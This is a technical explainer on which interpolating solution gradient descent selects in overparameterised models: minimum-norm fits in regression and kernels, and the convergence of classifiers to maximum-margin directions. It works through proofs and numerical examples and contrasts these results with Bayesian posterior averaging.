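# How gradient descent chooses among models that fit the data: minimum norm, maximum margin, and the comparison with Bayesian posteriors

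## The problem: many models fit the same data

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Modern models often have far more parameters than there are examples. Many different settings of the parameters then match the examples perfectly but give different predictions for new cases, so the trained model's predictions also depend on which setting the training procedure reaches. For neural networks, that procedure is nearly always some version of gradient descent. Mathematicians know exactly which of the perfectly fitting settings gradient descent reaches in some simple models, and have partial results for deep networks. Bayesian methods instead keep every fitting setting and give each a weight.

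Standard results in learning theory concern a learner that picks, from some class of functions, one that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this rule doesn't specify how to break ties. Learning theorists could ignore this while the class was small, because their guarantees covered every function in it at once. For a class as large as that of a modern network, those guarantees become vacuous, and how the learner breaks ties starts to matter.

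### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model with parameter vector θ maps an input x to an output f(x; θ). The model class is the set of functions that some setting of θ can produce, such as all straight lines or all functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute. The training set consists of n pairs, each an input with its label. A loss measures the mismatch between output and label, and training lowers the average loss over the n pairs.

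Regression, where labels are real numbers, usually uses the squared loss, (f(x; θ) − y)², which is zero exactly when the output equals the label. In classification with two classes, coded −1 and +1, the output is a score whose sign gives the prediction, so the product y·f(x; θ) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x; θ))) and the exponential loss is exp(−y·f(x; θ)). Both fall as this product grows, but neither reaches zero at any finite score. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that if a linear classifier already labels every example correctly, scaling up its parameters therefore keeps lowering the loss indefinitely. Only the direction of the parameter vector converges, and it converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

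Gradient descent begins at some starting point θ₀ and repeatedly steps downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here L is the average loss, ∇L its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the version most used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit as the step size goes to zero, in which θ follows dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The flow is easier to analyse, but Vardi notes that gradient descent with a finite step size cannot settle stably in a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η. Real training therefore rules out some solutions that the flow could reach.

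An interpolating solution is a setting of θ that fits every training example exactly, with zero squared loss in regression or every label correct in classification. A model is overparameterised when it has more freedom than the training set can constrain. In *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) also require training to reach an exact or nearly exact fit before they call a case overparameterised learning. This condition matters for language models, as discussed below.

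*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-parameter model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and label 1. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits this example exactly. At the new input (1, 0), the model predicts w₁, which can be any number. For example, the weights (1, 0), (0, ½) and (−9, 5) all fit the training example, but they predict 1, 0 and −9 at the new input.

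Gradient descent on the squared loss can start from (0, 0) and take small enough steps to converge. The gradient is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the weights move only along that direction and stop at (1/5, 2/5), on the line of weights that fit the data. This is the fitting solution nearest the start, which is also the pseudoinverse solution, and it predicts 0.2. From (1, 1), the same procedure ends at (3/5, 1/5) and predicts 0.6. We can also write each weight as a square, w = u², and run gradient descent on u from a small positive start. Zhao shows that the final weights approach (0, ½) as the start shrinks towards zero, so the prediction approaches 0. All three cases use the same data and the same loss as a function of the weights.

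The literature calls such a preference implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, because the algorithm favours some solutions over others although nothing in the loss specifies this preference. Whether the selected solution predicts well is a separate question, and Zhao warns against reading an answer into the name. Many accounts of why large networks predict well call a function "simple" because it is smooth or has a low norm, and go no further. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties such a property of a single function to good prediction in the way that the classical theorems do for small classes.

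### One solution or a weighted set

In Bayesian inference, the modeller chooses a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over parameter settings, before seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed labels D if θ were the true setting. The posterior p(θ | D) is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) sets out this procedure, whose last step is to average the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability.

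If the likelihood allows no error, the posterior is the prior restricted to the interpolating solutions (in classification, the version space) and rescaled. A likelihood that allows for noise also leaves some probability on parameter settings that don't fit a few of the labels.

If both weights in the two-weight example have independent standard normal priors and the data contain no noise, the posterior covers the whole line of weights that fit the data. Its predictions at (1, 0) have mean 0.2 and standard deviation about 0.9, so 1 and −0.5 are both still quite plausible. Gradient descent from the origin also predicts 0.2, though this agreement depends on the choice of prior and starting point. A single run of gradient descent gives no measure of the uncertainty in that prediction.

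*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) treats ordinary training as a crude form of Bayesian inference that puts all the posterior's weight on its highest point. This approximation loses little when the data have narrowed the posterior to a sharp peak. Wilson and Izmailov argue that for neural networks, the data usually leave open many different parameter settings that perform well, so averaging over the posterior can give different predictions from using a single solution. Gradient descent's solution also depends on the starting point and the algorithm, including how the modeller parameterizes the model, as well as on the data, while the posterior depends only on the data, the prior and the likelihood.

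### When every fitting solution is wrong

The right model may not be among the many that fit the data, and a perfect fit is no evidence that it is. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The experimenters replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, even when the labels had nothing to do with the pictures.

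No interpolating solution is correct in any of these situations:

- (a) The true rule is in the class, but the labels are noisy, so the true rule itself does not fit them exactly. Example: the truth is a straight line, the instrument errs a little, and a high-degree polynomial passes through every reading.
- (b) The truth is outside the class, yet the class can still fit the sample. Example: the truth is y = x², the class is all straight lines, and the sample has two points.
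- (c) The class cannot fit the sample at all. Example: three points on that parabola, and still only straight lines.

Learning theorists study all these cases as agnostic learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes this as a setting where labels may be noisy or inconsistent, or may follow a relationship that the class cannot represent, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best member of the class. This best-in-class predictor has the lowest expected loss on new data of any member, whether or not it is true.

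Noise, situation (a), usually enters regression as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is a random error with mean zero. For classification, Sterkenburg and colleagues consider a case where unreliable labels make even the best possible classifier err on a fraction q of new cases. An interpolating classifier makes no errors on the training set but errs on at least q of new cases, so its training error underestimates its error on new cases by at least q, however much data it was trained on. Every classifier is subject to this minimum error, and good interpolators differ from bad ones in how much error they add by fitting the noise.

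Situation (b) can arise without noise, as the parabola shows. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the straight line with the lowest expected squared error is y = x − 1/6, and its error is 1/180. If the two sample points are at x = 0 and x = ½, the line through them is y = x/2, with an expected error of 1/30, six times as large. Its training error is zero, so the larger expected error can't be detected from the sample. The best line crosses the parabola only near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, so it would fit the sample exactly only if both inputs were at those values. Even when the labels have no noise, then, a line that fits the data need not be the best available predictor. The 1/180 is called approximation error and comes from considering only straight lines. The remaining 1/36 is called estimation error and comes from choosing a line other than the best one. With one sample point instead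 of two, infinitely many lines would fit, and the estimation error would depend on which one was chosen.

Large language models are the obvious modern example of situation (c). In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks on random strings and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 7 terabytes. If the same rate holds at that size, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but compression would hardly close it. Dar and colleagues do not treat the pretraining of large language models as a standard case of interpolation, because these models often see their data only once or a few times and need not come near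 zero loss. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question whether harmless interpolation has any analogue in language modelling. Theorems about interpolating solutions therefore apply most directly to models that do fit their training sets, and only by analogy to pretraining at this scale.

Situation (b) may be permanent for some learners, even with a bigger network. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent that is part of the world it models is smaller than that world and cannot hold a fully detailed model of it, so the true world is not among its hypotheses. The paper adds that such an agent might know the right laws and initial conditions but still be unable to work out what follows from them. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea by treating the agent as a program running inside a universal computer,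 where it always has less capacity than its environment, no matter how large the agent grows.

When none of the models that fit the data is true, a learner can still follow one of two standards. A Bayesian learner still weights hypotheses by prior and likelihood, although all of them are false. An agnostic learner doesn't try to find a true hypothesis and aims for the lowest expected loss possible within its class. Gradient descent is designed only to reduce the loss on the training set. Does it still behave like a Bayesian, like a learner that finds the best available predictor, or like neither?

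## Minimum-norm solutions in linear regression

In linear regression with the squared loss, gradient descent that starts at zero reaches the solution that fits the data with the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. If it starts elsewhere, it reaches the fitting solution nearest to its starting point. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces this result to 1996 work by Engl and colleagues.

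### The proof

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let y be the vector of their labels. Suppose there are more weights than examples and no training input is a linear combination of the others. Then infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y, and the n × n matrix XXᵀ has an inverse. The loss L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient

∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

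where rᵢ is the model's current error on example i. (Averaging the loss over the examples only changes the effective step size.)

Every gradient is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the row space of X. The weight vector is the sum of a part inside the row space and a part orthogonal to it. Gradient descent changes only the first part, so the orthogonal part keeps its starting value. The orthogonal part doesn't affect the predictions on the training set, so the training errors don't depend on it.

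The errors also have to reach zero. One step of size η turns the error vector r into (I − ηXXᵀ)r, and repeated steps shrink it to zero if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) gives the same condition.

The limit w∞ thus fits the data and differs from the start w₀ only by a vector in the row space, so w∞ = w₀ + Xᵀa for some a. Substituting this into Xw∞ = y gives XXᵀa = y − Xw₀, which has exactly one solution. Hence

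w∞ = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

Any other fitting solution is w∞ + z with Xz = 0. Such a z is orthogonal to every training input and therefore to w∞ − w₀, so by Pythagoras

‖w∞ + z − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖z‖²

So w∞ is closer to the starting point w₀ than any other solution that fits the data. When w₀ = 0, the formula becomes w∞ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm interpolator.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that the argument depends on few details of the algorithm. It holds for stochastic gradient descent, because a gradient computed from a few examples is still a weighted sum of inputs. It also holds for any step sizes with which training converges to a fit and, when training starts from zero, for the usual forms of momentum. Any loss with a single finite minimum at the correct label, not just the squared loss,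 gives the same solution.

Changing the starting point, however, can make gradient descent end at any interpolating solution, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) notes. To reach the minimum-norm solution, gradient descent must start at a point with no component orthogonal to the training inputs, and zero is the obvious choice.

An explicit penalty can select the same solution that gradient descent from zero reaches without one. Zhao proves that the solution of ridge regression, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator as λ shrinks to zero.

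### One observation by hand

Take the single input (1, 2) again, this time with label 5. Each step of gradient descent is

w ← w − η(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)(1, 2)

With η = 0.1, every step halves the error. From the origin, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2). From (3, 0), where the model predicts 3 instead of 5, they go first to (3.2, 0.4) and converge to (3.4, 0.8). Both limits fit the observation, since 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and 3.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.

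At the new input (2, −1), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts 6. This input is orthogonal to (1, 2), so training doesn't change the prediction there, and the starting weights (3, 0) already predicted 6. A typical new input has one component in the row space and another orthogonal to it. The data determine the first component's contribution to the prediction, and the starting weights determine the second's. Drawing the starting weights at random therefore gives a random solution that fits the data, and under suitable conditions this solution is a draw from a Bayesian posterior.

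### Kernels and wide networks

Nothing in the proof requires the inputs to be raw measurements. Replace each x by a vector of features φ(x), such as powers of x or sine waves, and the model w·φ(x) is still linear in w. The trained weights are then a sum α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ), and the prediction at a new x is

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), with Kα = y

Here k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is the kernel, and K is the n × n matrix of its values on the training inputs. The predictions depend on the features only through k, so there can be infinitely many features. The norm of a function here is the smallest norm of any weight vector that produces it. Gradient descent from zero finds the function with the least norm that fits the data, and the squared norm of that function is yᵀK⁻¹y.

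The kernel determines what this norm penalises. *Overparameterization and generalization error* (Xie, Chou and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of fitting data with waves of random frequencies. As the number of waves grows, the minimum-norm fit approaches the least-norm function for the Gaussian kernel, whose function space contains only smooth functions.

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but very wide ones can stay close to a model that is. The linearisation of a network around its starting parameters θ₀ is

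f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. This is linear regression with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the feature vector, so gradient descent ends at the fitting parameters nearest to θ₀. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, use an earlier theorem that, under suitable random initialisation, the outputs of a network of width m and of its linearisation differ by an amount of order 1/√m throughout training. They then work out what "nearest to θ₀" means for the function that the network computes.

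Their simplest case has one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes max(0, Wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point −b/W and a sloping line on the other, so it puts a kink in the function at that point. In a wide network of this kind, training hardly moves the hidden units and mostly changes their output weights. To bend the function somewhere, it has to change the output weights of units whose kinks lie nearby. Many small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change, so the least-norm solution spreads each bend over many units. Jin and Montúfar prove that the trained network approaches the function g that fits the data and minimises

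∫ (g″(x) − f″(x; θ₀))² / ζ(x) dx

The second derivative measures curvature, so the norm penalises any curvature that training adds to the initial function. The weight ζ(x) depends on the distribution of the initial parameters, and it is large where the hidden units have many kinks or steep slopes. If W and b come from uniform distributions and the range of b is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. If both come from standard normal distributions, 1/ζ(x) is proportional to (1 + x²)², so the same bend is penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0.

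Consider three data points, (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with constant ζ and a network that starts as the zero function. The minimiser of the squared-curvature penalty is the natural cubic spline 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5|x|³, which predicts about 0.69 at x = ½. The tent 1 − |x| also fits the points and predicts 0.5 there, but its squared penalty is infinite because all its curvature is in one kink. An explicit penalty on the network's weights would favour the tent because, as Jin and Montúfar recall from earlier work, it controls the integral of |g″| rather than the integral of its square, and the integral of |g″| is 2 for the tent and 3 for the spline.

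The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent with small steps. It also requires the modeller to subtract a suitable straight line from the labels first, though the result holds approximately without this. If the initial function is not zero, its random bumps remain after training wherever the data do not correct them. For inputs with several dimensions, Jin and Montúfar obtain a similar result with a more complicated measure of curvature.

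All of this concerns networks that stay near their linearisation. Even a single hidden ReLU layer can depart from the linear pattern. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* reports that, in high dimensions, the least-norm solution amounts to least-norm linear fits to subsets of the training examples, and that the choice of subsets can depend on the data. Deeper parametrisations can replace the Euclidean norm with a different one.

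### Least norm in which coordinates?

The norm depends on the units of measurement, so "least norm" does not necessarily mean "simplest". Suppose someone records the first feature of the example in units half as large, so that its values double. The same set of functions fits the data, but a different one has the least norm. The training input becomes (2, 2), still with label 5, and the minimum-norm solution is (1.25, 1.25). This is (2.5, 1.25) in the old units, where gradient descent gave (1, 2). The new input (2, −1) becomes (4, −1), and the prediction there changes from 0 to 3.75.

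In general, multiplying feature j by sⱼ makes gradient descent from zero minimise the sum of wⱼ²/sⱼ² in the original coordinates. A feature with large values can change the predictions with only a small weight, so the solution relies on it more. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) makes the same observation about Fourier features and notes that rescaling changes the test error.

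Xie and colleagues calculate how large that difference can be. They sample a random periodic function at n equally spaced points, without noise, and fit it with D waves of different frequencies, where D is a multiple of n. Waves of frequency k, k + n, k + 2n and so on have identical values at these points, so the samples don't determine how to divide the amplitude among them. The plain minimum-norm solution divides it equally. Its expected error is 1 − n/D, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. With 100 samples and 1,000 waves, the expected error is 0.9.

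Minimizing a norm that penalizes high frequencies more heavily puts most of the amplitude on the lowest-frequency wave in each group. Xie and colleagues prove that, if the true function is smooth enough, a suitably weighted fit with more waves than samples predicts better than every fit with fewer waves than samples. The improvement comes from knowing that the true function is smooth and choosing the norm accordingly.

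Dar and colleagues found a similar dependence in simulations with 32 noisy examples and up to 128 features. When the true weights were concentrated on the features with the largest variance, the test error kept falling as they added features beyond the number needed to fit the data exactly. When most of the true weight was on low-variance features, the best model did not fit the data exactly.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object on similar grounds to calling any individual function simple. A hypothesis with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another, and a parameterization is also an encoding. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet for every n there is a set of n points that their signs can label in every possible way.

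Comparing norms across feature spaces is just as unreliable in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that a kernel model fitted exactly to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform reduced the error to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to about 390.

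### When a small norm limits the number of mistakes

Within one fixed feature space, a small norm does carry a guarantee. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, consider labels of −1 and +1 and a learner that receives examples one at a time. Before seeing each label, the learner predicts it with the minimum-norm interpolator of all earlier examples. Let fᵢ be the interpolator after i examples, and let R be the largest norm of any feature vector in the sequence. Then

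number of mistakes in n rounds ≤ R²‖fₙ‖²

The proof uses the same geometry as before. Suppose the learner's prediction for example i is off by e. To fit the new example while still fitting the old ones, the weights must move orthogonally to all earlier feature vectors, so only the part of the new feature vector orthogonal to the earlier ones helps. If that part has length s, the weights have to move by |e|/s, and by Pythagoras the squared norm grows by e²/s². Since s is at most R, the squared error e² is at most R² times the growth in the squared norm. Summing over all rounds, the total squared error is at most R²‖fₙ‖². A prediction with the wrong sign is off by at least 1, so each mistake adds at least 1 to the total, and the number of mistakes is also at most R²‖fₙ‖².

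If R = 1 and the final squared norm is 50, the learner made at most 50 mistakes, whether it saw 100 examples or 10,000. This bound holds for examples in any order and from any source, even if no true function exists. It requires only that an interpolator exist at every stage, which is the case for the Gaussian kernel as long as no input repeats.

To bound the error on new data, Liang and Recht add the assumptions that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the expected error never rises as examples arrive. The interpolator of n examples then has an error probability of at most E[R²‖fₙ‖²]/n. The second assumption can fail, because test error can peak where a model has only just enough parameters to fit the data, as Dar and colleagues describe, and adding examples to a fixed model moves it towards that peak. Without this assumption, a bound of the same form still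 holds for the average of the successive interpolators.

This bound comes close to the kind of theorem about individual functions that Sterkenburg and colleagues consider missing. But it takes the kernel as given, and it is useful only if the norm stays small as the data accumulate, which depends on the data. If the labels are coin flips, any learner gets half of them wrong on average, so the bound implies that R²‖fₙ‖² averages at least n/2.

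Liang and Recht work out one case in which the norm stays bounded and one in which it grows. In the first, the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the two clouds are centred at distance μ from the origin in opposite directions, and there are ψ times as many dimensions as examples (ψ > 1). The squared norm stays below about ψ/((ψ − 1)μ²) however many examples there are. For μ = 1 and ψ = 2, this limits the learner to about eight mistakes in total. In the second case, the labels are real numbers that follow a linear rule plus independent noise, and the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The analogous bound on squared error still applies, but the norm grows linearly with n, so dividing by n no longer brings the bound to zero. Liang and Recht leave open which realistic regression problems avoid this growth.

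## Maximum-margin solutions in linear classification

In regression, gradient descent converges to a specific set of weights. But when it trains a linear classifier on separable data with the logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. That direction alone determines which label a new input gets. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin. A hard-margin support vector machine explicitly optimizes for the same direction.

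### The theorem

Let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ be the i-th training input multiplied by its label. The weights w label example i correctly when w·zᵢ is positive, so the vectors zᵢ contain everything the loss needs:

L(w) = ℓ(w·z₁) + ℓ(w·z₂) + … + ℓ(w·zₙ)

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The data are separable, so some vector w* has w*·zᵢ > 0 for every i.
- The function ℓ is positive and smooth, and it decreases towards zero as the score grows.
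- For large scores u, the slope of ℓ shrinks like e^(−u). Both the logistic and the exponential loss have this exponential tail.
- The step size is fixed and below 2/(βσ²), where β is the fastest rate at which the slope of ℓ can change and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. (The exponential loss has no finite β, and for it a step below 1/L(w(0)) is enough.)

The starting point can be anywhere. After t steps, the weights are

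w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded. Its share of w(t) therefore shrinks to zero, and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

When a separating vector is scaled so that its smallest score is 1, its length is 1 divided by its margin. The shortest such vector, ŵ, therefore has the largest margin, 1/‖ŵ‖.

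The starting point matters less here than in regression. Gradient descent still never changes the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the training inputs, but the rest of the weight vector grows without limit, so that part becomes negligible by comparison.

### Why the closest points decide the direction

The weights have to diverge. For any separator w*,

w*·∇L(w) = ℓ′(w·z₁)(w*·z₁) + … + ℓ′(w·zₙ)(w*·zₙ)

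Every term is negative, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero. The gradient can only approach zero if every score w·zᵢ goes to infinity, so the length of w goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero.

As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest scores come to dominate the gradient. With the exponential loss,

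−∇L(w) = exp(−w·z₁) z₁ + … + exp(−w·zₙ) zₙ

Suppose the direction has settled and one example's score is 1.5 times the smallest. When the smallest score is 20, this example's score is 30, and its coefficient is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples that share the smallest score, called the support vectors, contribute noticeably.

The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps, and the starting point no longer matters. Their limiting direction is therefore a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Scaled so that the smallest score is 1, it has the form

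ŵ = α₁z₁ + … + αₙzₙ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless ŵ·zᵢ = 1

These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine. To see that they suffice, let v be any other vector with v·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Then v·ŵ = Σαᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ Σαᵢ = Σαᵢ(ŵ·zᵢ) = ‖ŵ‖². Since v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, v is at least as long as ŵ.

This argument assumes that the direction converges. The full proof avoids this by substituting ŵ log t into the gradient descent equation. The coefficient of a support vector is then exp(−log t) = 1/t, and ŵ log t also grows at the rate ŵ/t, so the leading terms cancel. Soudry and colleagues show that the remaining terms have a finite sum, except in degenerate data sets where some support vector has αᵢ = 0. Those cases need a longer proof and produce the log log t term.

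### The intercept

The theorem covers classifiers of the form w·x, whose boundary passes through the origin. Most classifiers also have an intercept b, which people usually handle by appending a constant 1 to every input and treating b as one more weight. The theorem then applies to the extended inputs, but gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖².

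The support vector machine and gradient descent can disagree even in one dimension. With a minus example at x = −1 and a plus example at x = 5, the support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at x = 2, with w = 1/3 and b = −2/3. Gradient descent converges to the direction w = 1/2, b = −1/2, which puts the boundary at x = 1. Gradient descent's boundary also depends on where the x-axis has its zero, because moving the origin changes how large b has to be.

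### Two points, worked exactly

The margin converges slowly to its maximum. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues give an example in which the gap shrinks no faster.

A data set of two points shows what this means. Let z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 2), and use the exponential loss, so L(w) = e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Under gradient flow, each weight follows its own equation:

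dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂)

From a start at zero, the solution is

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

The constraints of the hard-margin problem are w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, ½). Its direction is 26.6 degrees above the first axis, and its margin is 0.894. The residual w(t) − ŵ log t converges to (0, ln 2), as expected from the theorem. The last column of the table gives the classifier's label for a new point, (−1, 1.5).

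| Time t | Training loss | Direction (degrees) | Margin | Label of (−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 2 | 63.4 | 0.447 | plus |
| 2 | 0.44 | 45.0 | 0.707 | plus |
| 10 | 0.12 | 37.8 | 0.791 | plus |
| 100 | 0.012 | 33.0 | 0.839 | minus |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 31.0 | 0.857 | minus |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 28.8 | 0.876 | minus |
| limit | 0 | 26.6 | 0.894 | minus |

The classifier labels both training points correctly from the first instant. The label of the new point flips near t = 61, when the loss has already fallen to about 0.02. A run that stops at t = 50 has a perfect training record and a small loss, and it disagrees with the max-margin classifier about this point. To bring the direction within one degree of its limit, t has to reach nearly 50 trillion. (Time here corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so with a step of 0.1 the table's t = 1,000,000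 takes ten million steps.)

The starting point also affects a finite run. A run that starts at (0, 3) instead of the origin converges to the same direction, but the label flips at about t = 207.

The theorem gives the direction that training converges to, but a real run may stop well short of it. Every direction strictly between 0 and 90 degrees labels both training points correctly, and a Bayesian posterior would spread probability over all of them. Gradient descent passes through a range of these directions and converges to a single one if it runs long enough.

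The result also depends on the loss having an exponential tail. Suppose the loss is instead 1/u for positive scores u, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. On the same two points, w₁ then grows like (3t)^(1/3) and w₂ like (3t/2)^(1/3), so the direction tends to 38.4 degrees and the new point keeps the label plus forever. Soudry and colleagues likewise report a follow-up result that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin direction.

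### Rising test loss

The max-margin classifier usually gets some new examples wrong, and the score on these becomes more and more negative as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the classifier mislabels even one example in a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), the logistic loss on that set grows at least in proportion to log t. The error rate can improve at the same time, because it depends only on the direction of the weights.

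They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Using the validation loss to decide when to stop would have ended training too early. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of network, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

### The early part of training

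The 1/log t rate describes very late training. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) studies early training. In Bao's simulations, the weight vector quickly turned most of the way towards the max-margin direction, then mainly grew longer.

Bao proves a weaker result, which assumes that the inputs have length at most one and that the largest margin is γ. The theorem covers the period until the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ reaches about γ, or about √γ if the average of the vectors zᵢ nearly coincides with the unit max-margin direction. During this period the cosine rises roughly like log log t, and a matching lower bound shows that it cannot rise faster with small steps.

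For γ = 0.1, a cosine of √γ still means an angle of 72 degrees. In the two-point example, the path is already closer than this when it leaves the origin, at 37 degrees from the limit. The proof's time bound is also far too large to be practical when the margin is small. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the time needed to raise the cosine by 0.1 is e to a power greater than 10⁸⁶. Bao lists the gap between the guaranteed alignment and the much better alignment in simulations as an open problem, and suggests that closing it will take further assumptions about the data.

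### The algorithm sets the norm

"Largest margin" so far has meant largest relative to the Euclidean, or L2, length of the weights. Other algorithms measure length differently. Steepest descent moves in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest among all moves of length one, and the answer depends on the norm that defines length:

- With the L2 norm, it follows the gradient.
- With the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, it changes only the weight with the steepest slope.
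- With the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value, it moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient.

Gunasekar and colleagues, who also gave the general argument for regression, showed that for a general norm, the limit is the direction with the largest margin relative to that norm.

A single training example, z = (1, 2), shows the difference. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to (1, 2). L1 steepest descent changes only the second weight, so it moves along (0, 1), and L∞ steepest descent moves along (1, 1). All three label the training example correctly. The L1 solution classifies the new input (3, −1) as negative, while the other two classify it as positive. Only the L∞ solution classifies (3, −2) as positive.

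#### AdaBoost and the L1 margin

AdaBoost combines many simple classifiers into one by weighted voting, adjusting one voting weight at a time. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) describes it as coordinate descent on the exponential loss. The paper points out that scaling any separating vector up to infinity minimises this loss, so low loss cannot explain a large margin. The explanation must lie in the path the algorithm takes, and the same reasoning applies to the whole subject.

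According to *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021), AdaBoost with an infinitesimally small learning rate converges to a solution with the largest L1 margin. Ordinary AdaBoost takes larger steps and can end with a smaller margin. *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting* (2013) proves that multiplying those steps by a small constant brings the margin close to the maximum.

#### Adam and the L∞ margin

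Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each coordinate by an estimate of that coordinate's typical size. All the weights then move by similar amounts, as in L∞ steepest descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam, which computes each gradient from all the examples, converges to the largest L∞ margin if its step sizes decrease suitably.

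That result concerns Adam without the small constant ε that implementations add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. Its final limit is then the L2 max-margin direction. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out how long this takes. If the step size decreases like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps of order (log 1/ε)². The classifier's direction takes far longer to change, because its weight vector is already long and new steps hardly turn it. The number of steps needed to reach a given L2 margin larger than the L∞ solutions achieve grows as a power of 1/ε, though the exponent is still unknown.

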